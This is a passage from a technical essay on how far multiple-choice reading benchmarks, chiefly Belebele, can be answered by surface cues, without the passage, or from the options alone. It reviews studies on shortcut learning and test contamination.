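2. Overlap between the option and the question.
3. Whether the option comes from the passage sentence that the question overlaps with.
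4. How often the option has any overlap with the question.
5. Overlap between the option and the other options.
6. Length in characters and in words.

The second and fourth are nearly the same. Together the six cover most of the rules listed above, though not type matching or extreme wording.

The team used these features to judge each round of questions and discard those that failed, about 20% in the final round. They then ran t-tests, which compare a feature's average in two groups and estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. That probability, the p-value, was 0.81 for Belebele, so the right and wrong answers had very similar averages. For MCTest it was below 0.01. The paper gives one p-value for all six features and does not explain how the team combined them.

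A p-value of 0.81 makes a large average difference very unlikely, but the test could miss a small one. If half of the 2,700 distractors share a word with the passage, the test would probably miss a difference of up to about four percentage points between their rate of overlap and that of the 900 right answers. A difference of that size would raise the score of a model that always chose an overlapping option by just under two points, so the screening could have missed a small advantage over chance, but not one as large as MCTest's.

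Averages can also hide a pattern. If the right answer were the longest option in half the questions and the shortest in the other half, its average length could equal that of the distractors, yet a model that guessed between the longest and shortest options would score 50%. A rule that applies to only a few questions is just as hard to see in an average. If one question in twenty asked what the passage does not mention, and the absent-option rule were right on half of those, it would raise the overall score only 1.25 points above chance.

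The checks also cover only the English questions. Translation changes which words the passage and the options share, but the paper reports no checks on the other 121 language variants.

### The bag-of-words classifier

As a second safeguard, Bandarkar and colleagues trained a logistic regression model that answers from bags of words. It scored at best 28% on Belebele and 44% on MCTest. How much these scores show depends on how they trained the model, which they don't describe.

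If the model trained on other English datasets, its 28% score means that word patterns from those datasets do not carry over to Belebele. If it trained on one part of Belebele and answered another, it had at most 900 questions to learn from. That is very few for a model with a separate weight for each word, so it might have missed a real pattern. If it trained and was scored on the same 900 questions, 28% would be remarkably low, because such a model can usually memorise some of its training data.

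What the bags contain matters as well. The simplest version gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

$$s_i = u \cdot P + v \cdot Q + w \cdot O_i$$

A linear bag-of-words classifier scores option i as u·P + v·Q + w·O_i, where P, Q and O_i are the bags for the passage, the question and the option, and u, v and w are the weights. The first two terms are the same for all four options, so only the option's own words can affect the choice. The classifier can learn that options with "never" tend to be wrong, but it cannot learn to prefer an option that shares words with the passage unless it has an extra feature that counts shared words.

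The classifier's 44% on MCTest suggests that it could use surface cues. BERT, a much stronger Google model from 2018, reached only 38.3% on the main MCTest set when Si and colleagues trained it on the options alone. Belebele's English questions therefore most likely offer few cues to a program that counts words. The classifier's results are less informative about larger models, which can combine weak cues in ways that logistic regression cannot.

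### Do models learn such rules?

A rule that would work on a dataset is a problem only if models learn it. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each of their datasets and then altered the test items. In one experiment, they scrambled the words of each question and its distractors and added the resulting string to the end of the passage. A reader can ignore this meaningless string, but BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on the middle-school part of RACE and from 64.7% to 34.5% on the high-school part. On the main MCTest set, adding a passage sentence to each distractor lowered BERT's accuracy from 69.3% to 19.1%, which is below chance.

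They also tracked BERT's prediction on one question with two options, "when pizza delivered" (correct) and "at the counter". They blanked out the wrong option, then rebuilt it one piece at a time from its own words mixed with a scrambled sentence from the passage. BERT initially gave the right answer a probability of 89%. This fell to 46% when they added the word "number" and to 10% after all twelve pieces.

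These drops are strong evidence that BERT relied on matching words, but they may overstate how much, because BERT was not trained on scrambled text and any model can behave oddly on unfamiliar input. In another experiment, Si and colleagues removed the questions from the training data but kept them in the test. BERT still scored about 58% on both parts of RACE. It had learned to choose the option that fits the passage. Doing that is partly word matching and partly reading, because a distractor often contradicts the text.

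*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; a different team from the makers of RACE) examined the order in which models learn. The researchers took questions whose answer is a stretch of the passage and made two versions of each. One example asks when Luther graduated. In the hard version, the passage says he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to connect "graduate" with the degree. In the shortcut version, 1506 is the only date, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer.

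One study trained two models, BERT and the older BiDAF, on mixtures of questions in which 0% to 90% could be answered with a shortcut. On hard questions, which had no shortcut, BiDAF's F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one, was 69% after training on hard questions alone and 55% when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. BERT's score on hard questions declined in the same way, but its score on shortcut questions changed little, so a developer who tested only on those would not have noticed the decline.

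In a second set of experiments, they trained BERT on one version at a time. It reached 90% on the shortcut questions after 250 training steps and on the hard ones after 350. When they blocked part of its last layer, it needed 96 units to reach 91% on the shortcut questions, against 384 for the hard ones. A model therefore tends to find the easy rule first. Training adjusts a model in response to its errors, so once the easy rule gets most questions right, few errors remain to move the model towards a better one.

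The rewordings in these datasets came from machine translation and were good but not perfect. Of 36 usable hard questions that the researchers checked, 30 required the reader to recognise a paraphrase. The larger limitation is that both models are small by current standards and the questions aren't multiple-choice. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested five BERT-type models and found that the larger ones were more likely to rely on the relevant words when comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films. Size did not help the models work out who a pronoun refers to, and even the larger ones had trouble with new kinds of example.

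### Could fine-tuning on RACE teach the rules?

This matters for Belebele because Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned their three small models on older datasets, with more than half of the questions coming from RACE. The longest-option rule gains about four points on RACE, but it does much better on MCTest and MCScript2.0, which were also in the mix. MCScript2.0 has only two options per question, so the team added answers to other questions to bring the total to four. If those questions came from other stories, the added options would often have nothing to do with the passage, and a model could learn to discard options that don't match it.

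The training data probably rewarded some surface rules. A survey by Ho and colleagues describes an experiment on RACE in which researchers replaced one wrong option with an irrelevant one and concluded that models were exploiting statistical biases in the dataset.

But a rule learned on RACE helps on Belebele only if Belebele has the same pattern, and the screening removed most such patterns from the English questions. A model that always chose the longest option would score about 25% there. Bandarkar and colleagues also chose the final training mix that gave the best English score on Belebele itself, which would favour training questions whose lessons carry over. After this training, the three models scored 76% to 79% in English, far more than any rule in this section could produce.

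Heuristics could matter more in languages that a model can hardly read, because it has little else to rely on. After tuning on English questions, the three models scored 33% to 35% in Bambara and 29% to 32% in Jingpho, a language spoken in Myanmar and neighbouring countries. Either a weak heuristic or some real knowledge of the language could produce these scores.

### Matching strings in an unknown language

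Translated benchmarks may allow one more heuristic, which is matching names and numbers. A passage in Bambara still contains names, numerals and words borrowed from French. The question and options repeat some of these, and Belebele's translators had to keep names, dates and units exactly as they appeared in the translated passage. A model that knows no Bambara could find the name from the question in the passage and choose the option with the number nearest to it.

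Ordinary words can also match, in any script. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) found that a tokenizer may cut text in a rare script almost into single bytes. It reports 0.99 tokens per byte for Santali, an Indian language, in a DeepSeek model. Such fragments carry no meaning for the model, but it can still match two copies of a word because both give the same sequence of bytes.

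None of the studies above measures how much string matching raises scores on Belebele, so its effect there remains a hypothesis. The published scores offer some indirect evidence for and against it. After tuning on English, the three small models averaged 25.2% in Tibetan and Shan, which have their own scripts, and 30.8% in four small languages written in Latin letters (Bambara, Jingpho, Nigerian Fulfulde and Nyanja). We would expect this gap if the models match strings, because a number or a foreign name is easier to recognise in familiar letters. However, borrowed vocabulary and knowledge of related languages would also help in Latin script, and the four languages are only examples.

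Llama 2 70B seems to gain little from matching details such as numbers between the passage and the options. Its Belebele scores in Fulfulde, Shan and Tibetan average 25.4%, which leaves room for a gain of at most two points over chance, although a model that does so well in English could certainly match a number. Either such matches rarely give away the answer in Belebele, or the model didn't use them. Fine-tuning might teach a model to use them, while five examples in a prompt may not.

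Three tests could settle it:

- Run the overlap rules on all 122 variants, with ties scored as above. This needs no language model. If choosing the option with the most words in the passage scored 30% in Bambara, it could account for half of the small models' lead there.
- Separate the questions whose options contain names or numerals from the others, and compare a model's accuracy on the two groups in languages it barely knows. The same comparison in English has to serve as a baseline, since questions about names and numbers may simply be easier. With 200 questions in a group the standard error at chance is about three points, so the tester should pool many languages.
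- Replace every ordinary word in the English version with an invented one, always the same invention for the same word, and leave names and numerals alone. Word endings would need the same treatment. The result is a language that no model has seen, with all the matches intact. A score above chance would have to come from matching, or from a model clever enough to work out the code. To check for the second, the tester can give each question its own set of invented words, so that nothing learned from one question helps with the next.

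## How many questions can be answered without the passage?

Most of the heuristics above compare the options with the passage, so they fail when the passage is missing. But a model can also get a reading question right without using the passage. To see how often this happens, testers run a passage-free test, in which the model sees only the question and the options. They compare its score with chance and with its score when it has the passage.

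A model can score above chance without the passage for several reasons. It may already know the fact, for example that dragonflies don't fold their wings back. It may have seen the test question in its training data and remember the answer. Or the question and options may give the answer away, for instance because two of the distractors make no sense. The passage-free score doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't distinguish reading from word matching, because a model that picks the option with the most words from the passage loses its advantage when the passage is removed, as a careful reader does.

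Testers can leave the passage out of the prompt, which measures how well an already trained model answers without it. They can also train a model on thousands of questions without passages, and then it learns the question writers' habits as well. Most published results come from the second method.

### The first experiments

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, complained that papers introducing new reading tests often did not report how well a model does without the question or the passage. They trained three kinds of model on five popular tests, using the normal input and question-only and passage-only versions. The question-only version replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. The passage-only version paired each passage with a random question.

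The table shows the four best-known of the five tests. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and picks the word missing from the next one. In the other two multiple-choice tests, it picks the name missing from a sentence about a news story. In SQuAD, it marks a stretch of the passage as its answer, and the SQuAD figures are F1 scores.

| Test | Guessing | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
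|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | about 29% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | about 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | – | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The question-only model found about half of the missing words in the Children's Book Test, because the rest of the sentence reveals a lot about the missing word. For missing prepositions, a simpler model scored 56.9% from the question alone and 55.2% with the story, so the story did not help.

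Of the two news tests, CNN replaces every name with a code, so a model cannot use facts it learned about a politician or an athlete, while Who-did-What leaves the names in. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models memorised facts about particular people in Who-did-What.

SQuAD looks very hard to answer without the passage, partly because its format requires a model to mark the answer in the passage. A multiple-choice test always includes the right answer among its options, so the question writers have to make sure a model can't pick it out without the passage.

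Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every paper on a new reading test report question-only and passage-only scores. They also doubted this would happen, since reviewers may rate a dataset paper higher if it leaves out unfavourable results.

### Counting the options that stay plausible

In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained the language model ELECTRA on each of three sets of four-option questions, with and without the passages. RACE++ is an extended version of RACE, COSMOSQA asks for common-sense conclusions from short texts, and ReClor tests logical reasoning at graduate level.

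| Test | With passage | Without passage | Share of the lead over chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0% | 57.3% | 54% |
| COSMOSQA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 73% |
| ReClor | 69.8% | 51.8% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. On RACE++, for example, the lead over chance is 32.3 points without the passage and 60.0 points with it, so 54% of the normal model's lead over guessing is no evidence of reading. That doesn't show that the model ignored the passage on 54% of the questions it knew, because it may read a passage even when it could answer without it.

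Some of this skill carries over between tests. After passage-free training on RACE++, the model scored 54.0% on COSMOSQA, which it had never seen. Liusie and colleagues conclude that the habits of one dataset's writers cannot be the whole explanation. That seems right for COSMOSQA, but much less so for ReClor, where the model trained on RACE++ scored 34.8%. The one trained on COSMOSQA scored 27.8%, which could be luck on 500 questions. The model scored 51.8% after training on ReClor itself, and most of that score probably came from patterns peculiar to ReClor.

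An average hides which questions are at fault, so they also measured each question separately. The passage-free model gives each option a probability, and the entropy H of these probabilities says how undecided it is. Raising 2 to the power H turns this into an effective number of options:

$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the model gives every option 25%, H is 2 and N is 4, as it should be for a question that depends on the passage. One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. If the model gives David 0% and the other three names equal probability, N is 3. If it gave one option 90% and the others 5%, 3% and 2%, N would be about 1.5.

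N measures how confident the model is, not whether it is right, so it is useful only if that confidence can be trusted. ELECTRA was slightly overconfident, so Liusie and colleagues rescaled its probabilities. After this correction, its accuracy rose steadily as N fell. N was close to 1 on many RACE++ questions and between 2 and 3 on others, where the model could rule out one or two distractors without the passage.

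Three graduate students then answered the 100 questions with the lowest N and the 100 with the highest, without passages and in mixed order. They got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second, while the model got 99% and 24%. I find this the most useful result in the paper. The students had no test data to remember, so memorised answers can't explain their 92%. Most of the questions that the model could answer without the passage were ones that an educated person could answer too.

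A second measure subtracts the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it, which shows how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty. The passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 questions with the highest values, and by less than 25 points on the 50 with the lowest. A few questions had negative values, meaning that the passage increased the model's uncertainty. The passage-free model did badly on these questions because the passage contradicted what one would normally expect.

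Professional exam writers do only a little better. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* repeats the experiment on English exams at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| B1 (intermediate) | 90.4% | 50.4% |
| B2 | 73.4% | 48.6% |
| C1 | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| C2 (near-native) | 64.1% | 48.7% |

The Cambridge analysis (2023) takes the steady right-hand column as a sign that the harder exams are harder because the reading is harder. That is plausible, but the C1 row also means that the system gained almost nothing from those passages. A reader who saw only the 56.9% would think it had understood a fair amount.

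*Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that models also did significantly better than chance on questions about conversations and listening exercises when given only part of the transcript or none of it.

### Students without the passages

Educational researchers debated this question about people long before anyone raised it about language models. In the best-known study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better than other students, and the questions that were hard in the normal test tended to be hard without the passages too.

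These correlations worried critics more than the scores did. If the same people score highest with and without the passages, a test can rank people sensibly while measuring something other than reading. Rankings of language models have the same weakness. A larger model usually knows more and reads better, so a leaderboard could look reasonable even if most of the points came from knowledge.

Sorrells and Britton (1997), in *An Improved Measure of Reading Skill*, summarise what Katz's group found about why questions can be answered without the passage. On more than 60% of the questions, students without the passage chose the right answer more often than the wrong ones, although the distractors should have looked at least as attractive. On about a quarter of the SAT questions, other questions or options gave useful hints.

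Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave able students at eight schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, and then used a questionnaire to ask how they had answered them. The students mostly said that they had worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions about it, or had chosen answers that fitted the other questions. These strategies also worked better than the others. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students scored above chance but below the 10,000 who had taken the same questions with the passages.

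One of the two arguments the test's defenders made in reply came from Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* They described each question by 65 features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question, and used regression to see which predicted its difficulty when the passage was present. According to the critics' answer, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, passage features explained a lot of the variation, sometimes more than half, and question features explained little.

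Freedle and Kostin (1999), in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, later found much the same for 337 listening questions from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. Features of the talk, or of how the question related to the talk, explained at least a third of the variation.

I don't think this settles much. A regression with 46 passage features and only 19 question features has more ways to make the passage look important. More importantly, the passage can matter to students who have it even if many questions can be answered without it.

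Freedle and Kostin's other argument is better. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), they showed that students without a passage guessed better when the missing passage had more questions. The students were piecing together a text from the questions, which takes some of the same skills as reading one but isn't needed in the real exam. On this view, the passage-free test exaggerates the problem.

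This defence doesn't carry over to language models, which normally see one question at a time. ELECTRA scored 57% on RACE++ without seeing any other questions. Critics also rejected the defence for students. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) tested two forms of the revised exam with and without passages, again found scores far above chance without them, and judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed.

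It is possible to write questions that people can't reliably answer without the passage. *PoTeC*, a German collection of eye movements recorded during reading, tested its four-option questions in an online survey without the texts. Everyone, including the graduates, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Belebele without its passages

Belebele's rules forbid questions that a person could answer without the passage, and Bandarkar and colleagues encouraged writers to add "According to the passage" to questions that might be ambiguous. But their paper reports no passage-free score for any language model, and nobody seems to have published one since, either for models from 2024 to 2026 or for older ones.

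Knowing the facts could well help despite the rule. In one of the insect questions, for example, folding its wings back would hardly improve an insect's food supply or help it find mates, so a test-taker could rule out those options and guess between hiding spaces and flight speed, with a 50% chance of being right. The question obeys the rule because nobody could be certain of the answer without the passage, but its effective number of options is probably closer to two than four.

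This matters most for modest English scores. Llama 1 7B scored 37.3%, which is 12 points above chance. Without passages, ELECTRA beat chance by more than twice that margin on each of the three tests above. The comparison is rough, because Llama was not trained on passage-free questions and Belebele's distractors may be better. Still, Llama could have reached 37.3% without using the passages.

Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation for above-chance passage-free scores in a low-resource language such as Zulu. A model has to understand the Zulu question and options to answer from memory, so a passage-free score well above chance would itself be evidence that the model knows some Zulu.

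The missing control is cheap, with 900 short questions per language. It would look something like this:

- Run the same model with the same scoring method twice, with and without the passage. If the prompt includes solved examples, remove their passages too.
- Use letter scoring. A chatbot asked what "the passage" says may reply that there is no passage, which would count as an error.
- Report how much of the lead over chance disappears. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes the share of accuracy lost, but this understates the effect, because a model that falls from 97% to 25% has lost everything it could lose and yet only 74% of its accuracy.
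- Compare the three sources of the passages. A model is more likely to know what a children's book says about insects than what a news story says about a local election.
- Give the questions to a few people as well, since the 97.6% for human readers has no passage-free score to go with it.

*OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from recent news, already reports each model's accuracy with and without the article. Annotators who had to answer before reading the article got only 10% right. Using recent news also keeps models from answering from memory, at least until newer models train on it.

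### Contamination

If a model scored well on Belebele without the passages, it might know the facts or it might remember the test. Bandarkar and colleagues warned that the questions might end up in training data once published, which would make comparisons unfair, especially for models tested with few or no examples. They published the questions anyway because they thought the value of an open benchmark far outweighed this risk.

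The FLORES-200 passages were public before the questions, and none of the 488 comes from the part of FLORES that its makers keep hidden. The clearest known case of contamination is BLOOMZ, which Bandarkar and colleagues left out of their analysis because it was trained on FLORES. They assumed that OpenAI had not trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on FLORES, but say they could not verify this.

BLOOMZ averaged about nine points more than Llama-2-chat 7B, a model of about the same size, but it is unclear how much of this gap is due to BLOOMZ's training on FLORES. BLOOMZ also trained on far more multilingual text, which would raise its scores even without contamination.

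What a model gains depends on what it has seen:

| In the training data | What the model could gain | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The English passage | It knows the facts | A higher passage-free score in English, and little change when the passage is in the prompt anyway |
| The passage with its translations | It recognises the passage in a small language and recalls the English text | A higher score with the passage in that language, and a drop on new passages |
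| The question with its right answer | It recalls the answer | A high passage-free score, and a drop when the tester rewords the question |

The second row is the difficult case for a multilingual benchmark. A model that has learned the Zulu and English versions of a passage as a pair could answer the Zulu question partly from the English text, and so appear to read Zulu well. A passage-free test would not detect this, because the model needs the Zulu passage as a cue. Detecting it would require new passages in Zulu.

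*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) includes a probe for the third row. The tester asks the question but prints the right answer next to all four letters. Nothing in the prompt then favours any letter, so a model must have seen the item before if it still picks the original correct letter more often than a constant guess would. The probe detects only exact copies, so it would miss items whose options a developer had shuffled before training.

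The models in the first Belebele paper could not have seen the questions, which were not yet public. In early 2024, *Beyond Probabilities* used Belebele because a recent test carries less risk of contamination. That reason no longer holds, because any model trained since then may have seen the questions. Part of the improvement between the 2023 and 2026 scores could therefore come from memorization.

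There is little direct evidence on whether models have memorised Belebele, since Deußer and colleagues did not run their contamination tests on it. Jev's scores of 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde are evidence against it having memorised all of Belebele. Developers who collected the benchmark by accident would probably have collected every language together, and a model that had memorised them all would not score so low in one. Jev could still have memorised the English questions, which circulate more widely.

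The link between Jev's scores on Belebele and on the topic-classification test SIB-200 doesn't rule out contamination, because both tests use FLORES sentences. If Jev's training data included FLORES translations, both scores would rise in the same languages.

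## Is finding the answer from the options alone a shortcut or a kind of reasoning?

In an options-only test, the model must choose an answer without seeing the passage or the question, whereas a passage-free test removes only the passage. Because the question determines which option is right, a model that can't see it should do no better than chance.

Many models score better than chance when given only the options, and researchers have usually treated this as a problem. They blame the dataset if its right answers look different from its distractors, or the model if it relies on such differences instead of answering the question. Piercy and colleagues take this view of video questions, and call exploiting the options unfaithful even when the answer is correct.

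Other researchers think it is hasty to call answering from the options alone a shortcut. Suppose the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Someone who knows that only trees are renewable can guess that the question asks for a renewable resource, and pick trees without seeing the question. That person has still used the science it was meant to test. Two studies led by Nishant Balepur of the University of Maryland looked for this kind of guessing in language models.

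### Three explanations

In the earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. They gave the models only the answer options, and each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. The baseline was the score from always choosing the letter that is most often right. The models beat it significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

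The researchers first checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They used the probe that prints the right answer next to all four letters, a variant with four blank options, and another with no options. Scores rose above the baseline only once, and then barely, so exact memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

A model might also simply like or dislike certain options, for instance those with "always" in them. To test this, the researchers showed it one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They turned the four verdicts into a score that can stand beside ordinary accuracy:

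$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0.25 & \text{if the model calls no option true} \\ 0 & \text{if it calls some options true, but not the right one} \\ 1/n & \text{if it calls } n \text{ options true, including the right one} \end{cases}$$

A model that judges each option separately and calls two true, including the right one, gets 0.5, because it would have to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together. The researchers infer that models compare the options, as a student might pick the only even number when the other three options are odd.

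This inference is weaker than it looks, because a true-or-false verdict doesn't record how plausible the model rates each option. A model that rates all four options plausible and the right one highest would choose correctly from the full list, but it gets only 0.25 under this rule. Some models also do badly on the true-or-false task itself, which is why the researchers left Falcon out of the comparison.

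On HellaSwag, by contrast, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher when they judged the options one by one. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, so the style of a single option can reveal whether it is right. T5-Large, an older and smaller model, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the options alone, well ahead of Llama 2 70B, but only about chance on ARC. The usual conclusion that the dataset is flawed therefore fits HellaSwag well. On ARC, the larger models probably drew on what they had learned in pretraining, since training on the dataset's own patterns did not help T5-Large.

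### Guessing the missing question

The remaining explanation is that models infer the question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question that would fit the options, then to answer it in a separate prompt. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the options-only prompt. When they replaced the model's question with a random one from the test set, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the models' questions contained some useful information.

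They then read 100 of the questions Llama 2 70B had generated for ARC. One researcher answered each question using Google, splitting the credit if several options fitted.

| Invented question | Share of the 100 | Score of the human who answered it |
|---|---|---|
| No option answers it | 15% | 0% |
| Same meaning as the original | 28% | 100% |
| Answerable, but a different question | 57% | 29.3% |

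Together these give a score of about 45%. Nearly all of the lead over chance comes from the 28 questions that the model reconstructed, since it did little better than guessing on the 57 where its question differed from the original.

The standard for "same meaning" was generous. One original question describes logging companies that cut down trees without planting new ones, and asks how this might affect people who need boards. The model's question asked what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low, and the researchers counted it as a match. Both questions test the same knowledge, but the model did not recover the situation in the original.

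Question guessing also doesn't fully explain how models succeed from the options alone. The plain options-only prompt and the two-step method agreed only moderately on which items they got right (0.32 on average, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers conclude that some of the success may come from surface cues.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They took 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level set covering 285 subjects, and gave the models no solved examples. Every model scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

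Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first. With the question present, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. (The study's introduction gives 27, but does not specify that all of those gains are significant.) With the options alone, reasoning helped in 15. Asking GPT-5 Mini for more effort made its reasoning much longer but only slightly raised its options-only score. If a model had to work out the hidden question step by step, more steps should have helped more. So it either guesses the question without writing out the steps or mostly does something simpler.

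The instructions also affected scores. The prompt told the models to use "any strategy necessary". Under a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3% on ARC. Drops like this came mainly from models declining to answer, which is arguably sensible when the question is missing.

To find out how the models choose, the researchers sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning on ARC, half of which had led to the right answer. They found five strategies:

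- recalling a fact that makes an option true, such as that living things need energy to survive
- discarding options that are false in themselves, such as one in which spiders eat grass
- naming a property that some of the options share
- guessing the missing question
- following a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

They regard only shallow cues as a real shortcut, because the other strategies use the skills the test is meant to measure, or skills beyond those. One researcher devised the categories and another independently labelled 20 examples, with 93% agreement.

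On ARC, reasoning that contained a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, which counts against the idea that such cues explain the models' success. However, none of the better strategies predicted success either, and on MMLU no strategy did. Trying to guess the question helped only when the guess was correct. When the models answered correctly on ARC, their guessed question matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

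### Which came first, the question or the answer?

The 83% is the best evidence that models reason their way to the answer, but it doesn't show whether they infer the question before or after choosing. A model could choose trees because they are the odd one out, then think of a question that fits, and that question would match the original just as well. The 9% is also partly to be expected, because a question that suits a wrong option is rarely the one the examiner asked.

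One example shows how a model can answer correctly without seeing the question. An ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, which is correct, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, and Gemini wrongly picked the glass bottle as the outlier. This is a single item, but the method is good because it changes the suspected cue without changing the knowledge needed to answer the question.

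Written reasoning cannot show whether a model reasoned before choosing its answer, because the model may write a plausible account that has little to do with how it chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models usually kept the same answer whether or not they wrote out reasoning. GPT-5 could identify the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. These checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the answer, but a justification invented afterwards could also pass the first two, and the researchers treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

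A model that can answer from the options alone also doesn't necessarily do so when it has the question. When the researchers read reasoning on the same items with the question included, they still found shallow cues, but usually after the model had already solved the problem. Piercy and colleagues ran a stronger test by letting three video-analysis agents finish their search with only the question, then showing them the options. Across six benchmarks, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than when the agents had the options from the start, so although they could have used the options to guide their search, they didn't need to.

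### When does it count as a flaw?

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a rule for checking benchmarks. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models solve it from the options alone and infer a question that differs from the real one. In the paper's example, the options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but a model that picks it after guessing that the question is about recycling has not.

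On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, this rule lowers the share of items with a shortcut from 83% to 6%. Under the same rule, the share is 31% for HellaSwag and 12% for MMLU. GPT-5 is one of the three models that answer the items, and it also judges whether two questions match. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, compared with 64% for always answering "no flaw". Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models.

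A model that can reconstruct the question from the options has not necessarily reasoned its way to the answer, because it can pick the odd one out first and then produce the right question. Counting reconstruction as reasoning also gives the benchmark too much credit. If models can rebuild a question from its options, the question adds little, even if rebuilding it takes skill.

A model can sometimes choose the right option from knowledge alone, without inferring the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* uses an exam for Ukrainian judges in which many options are complete legal statements. One item lists the right of a child under 14 to perform "minor everyday transactions" and, as a distractor, "various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code can tell which is real law. Ovcharov, who ran the study, removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer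 from the options alone. On the remaining items, without the questions, GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%, compared with the 25.0% that its preference for certain letters would have given it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Tests for memorised items found no sign that recall explained these results.

The same method scored at chance on LEXam, another law benchmark, whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". So options can reveal the answer only if they have content of their own, and a model with more knowledge can infer more from them.

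Finding the answer from the options alone is a mild problem on a law exam, because the model still knows the law, although it may be unable to apply it to a question. It is a more serious problem in reading comprehension, where the test is supposed to measure what a reader gets from the text. A model that infers the question from the options and answers it from general knowledge has reasoned well without reading the passage, so on a reading test this is both a shortcut and a kind of reasoning.

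### Options-only scores on reading tests

Neither of Balepur's two studies includes a dataset with passages, but older work does. Liusie and colleagues trained ELECTRA on the options alone as well as without the passage, and also on the passage and options without the question:

| Test | Options only | Question and options | Passage and options | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 41.8% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 85.0% |
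| COSMOSQA | 57.4% | 68.5% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| ReClor | 49.0% | 51.8% | 68.4% | 69.8% |

On RACE++, a model that sees only the options achieves 28% of the full model's lead over chance, and on the other two tests it achieves more than half. On ReClor, seeing the question barely improves performance, whether or not the model also sees the passage.

Si and colleagues got similar figures in 2019 with BERT, which scored 41.9% on the middle-school part of RACE and 45.3% on the high-school part after training on the options alone. This was not quite an options-only test, because the test items still included the passage and question, but BERT had not been trained to use them.

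Training on one dataset and testing on another helps to show what ELECTRA had learned. These are its options-only scores:

| Trained on | RACE++ | COSMOSQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 41.8% | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| COSMOSQA | 30.0% | 57.4% | 25.2% |
| ReClor | 26.1% | 18.3% | 49.0% |

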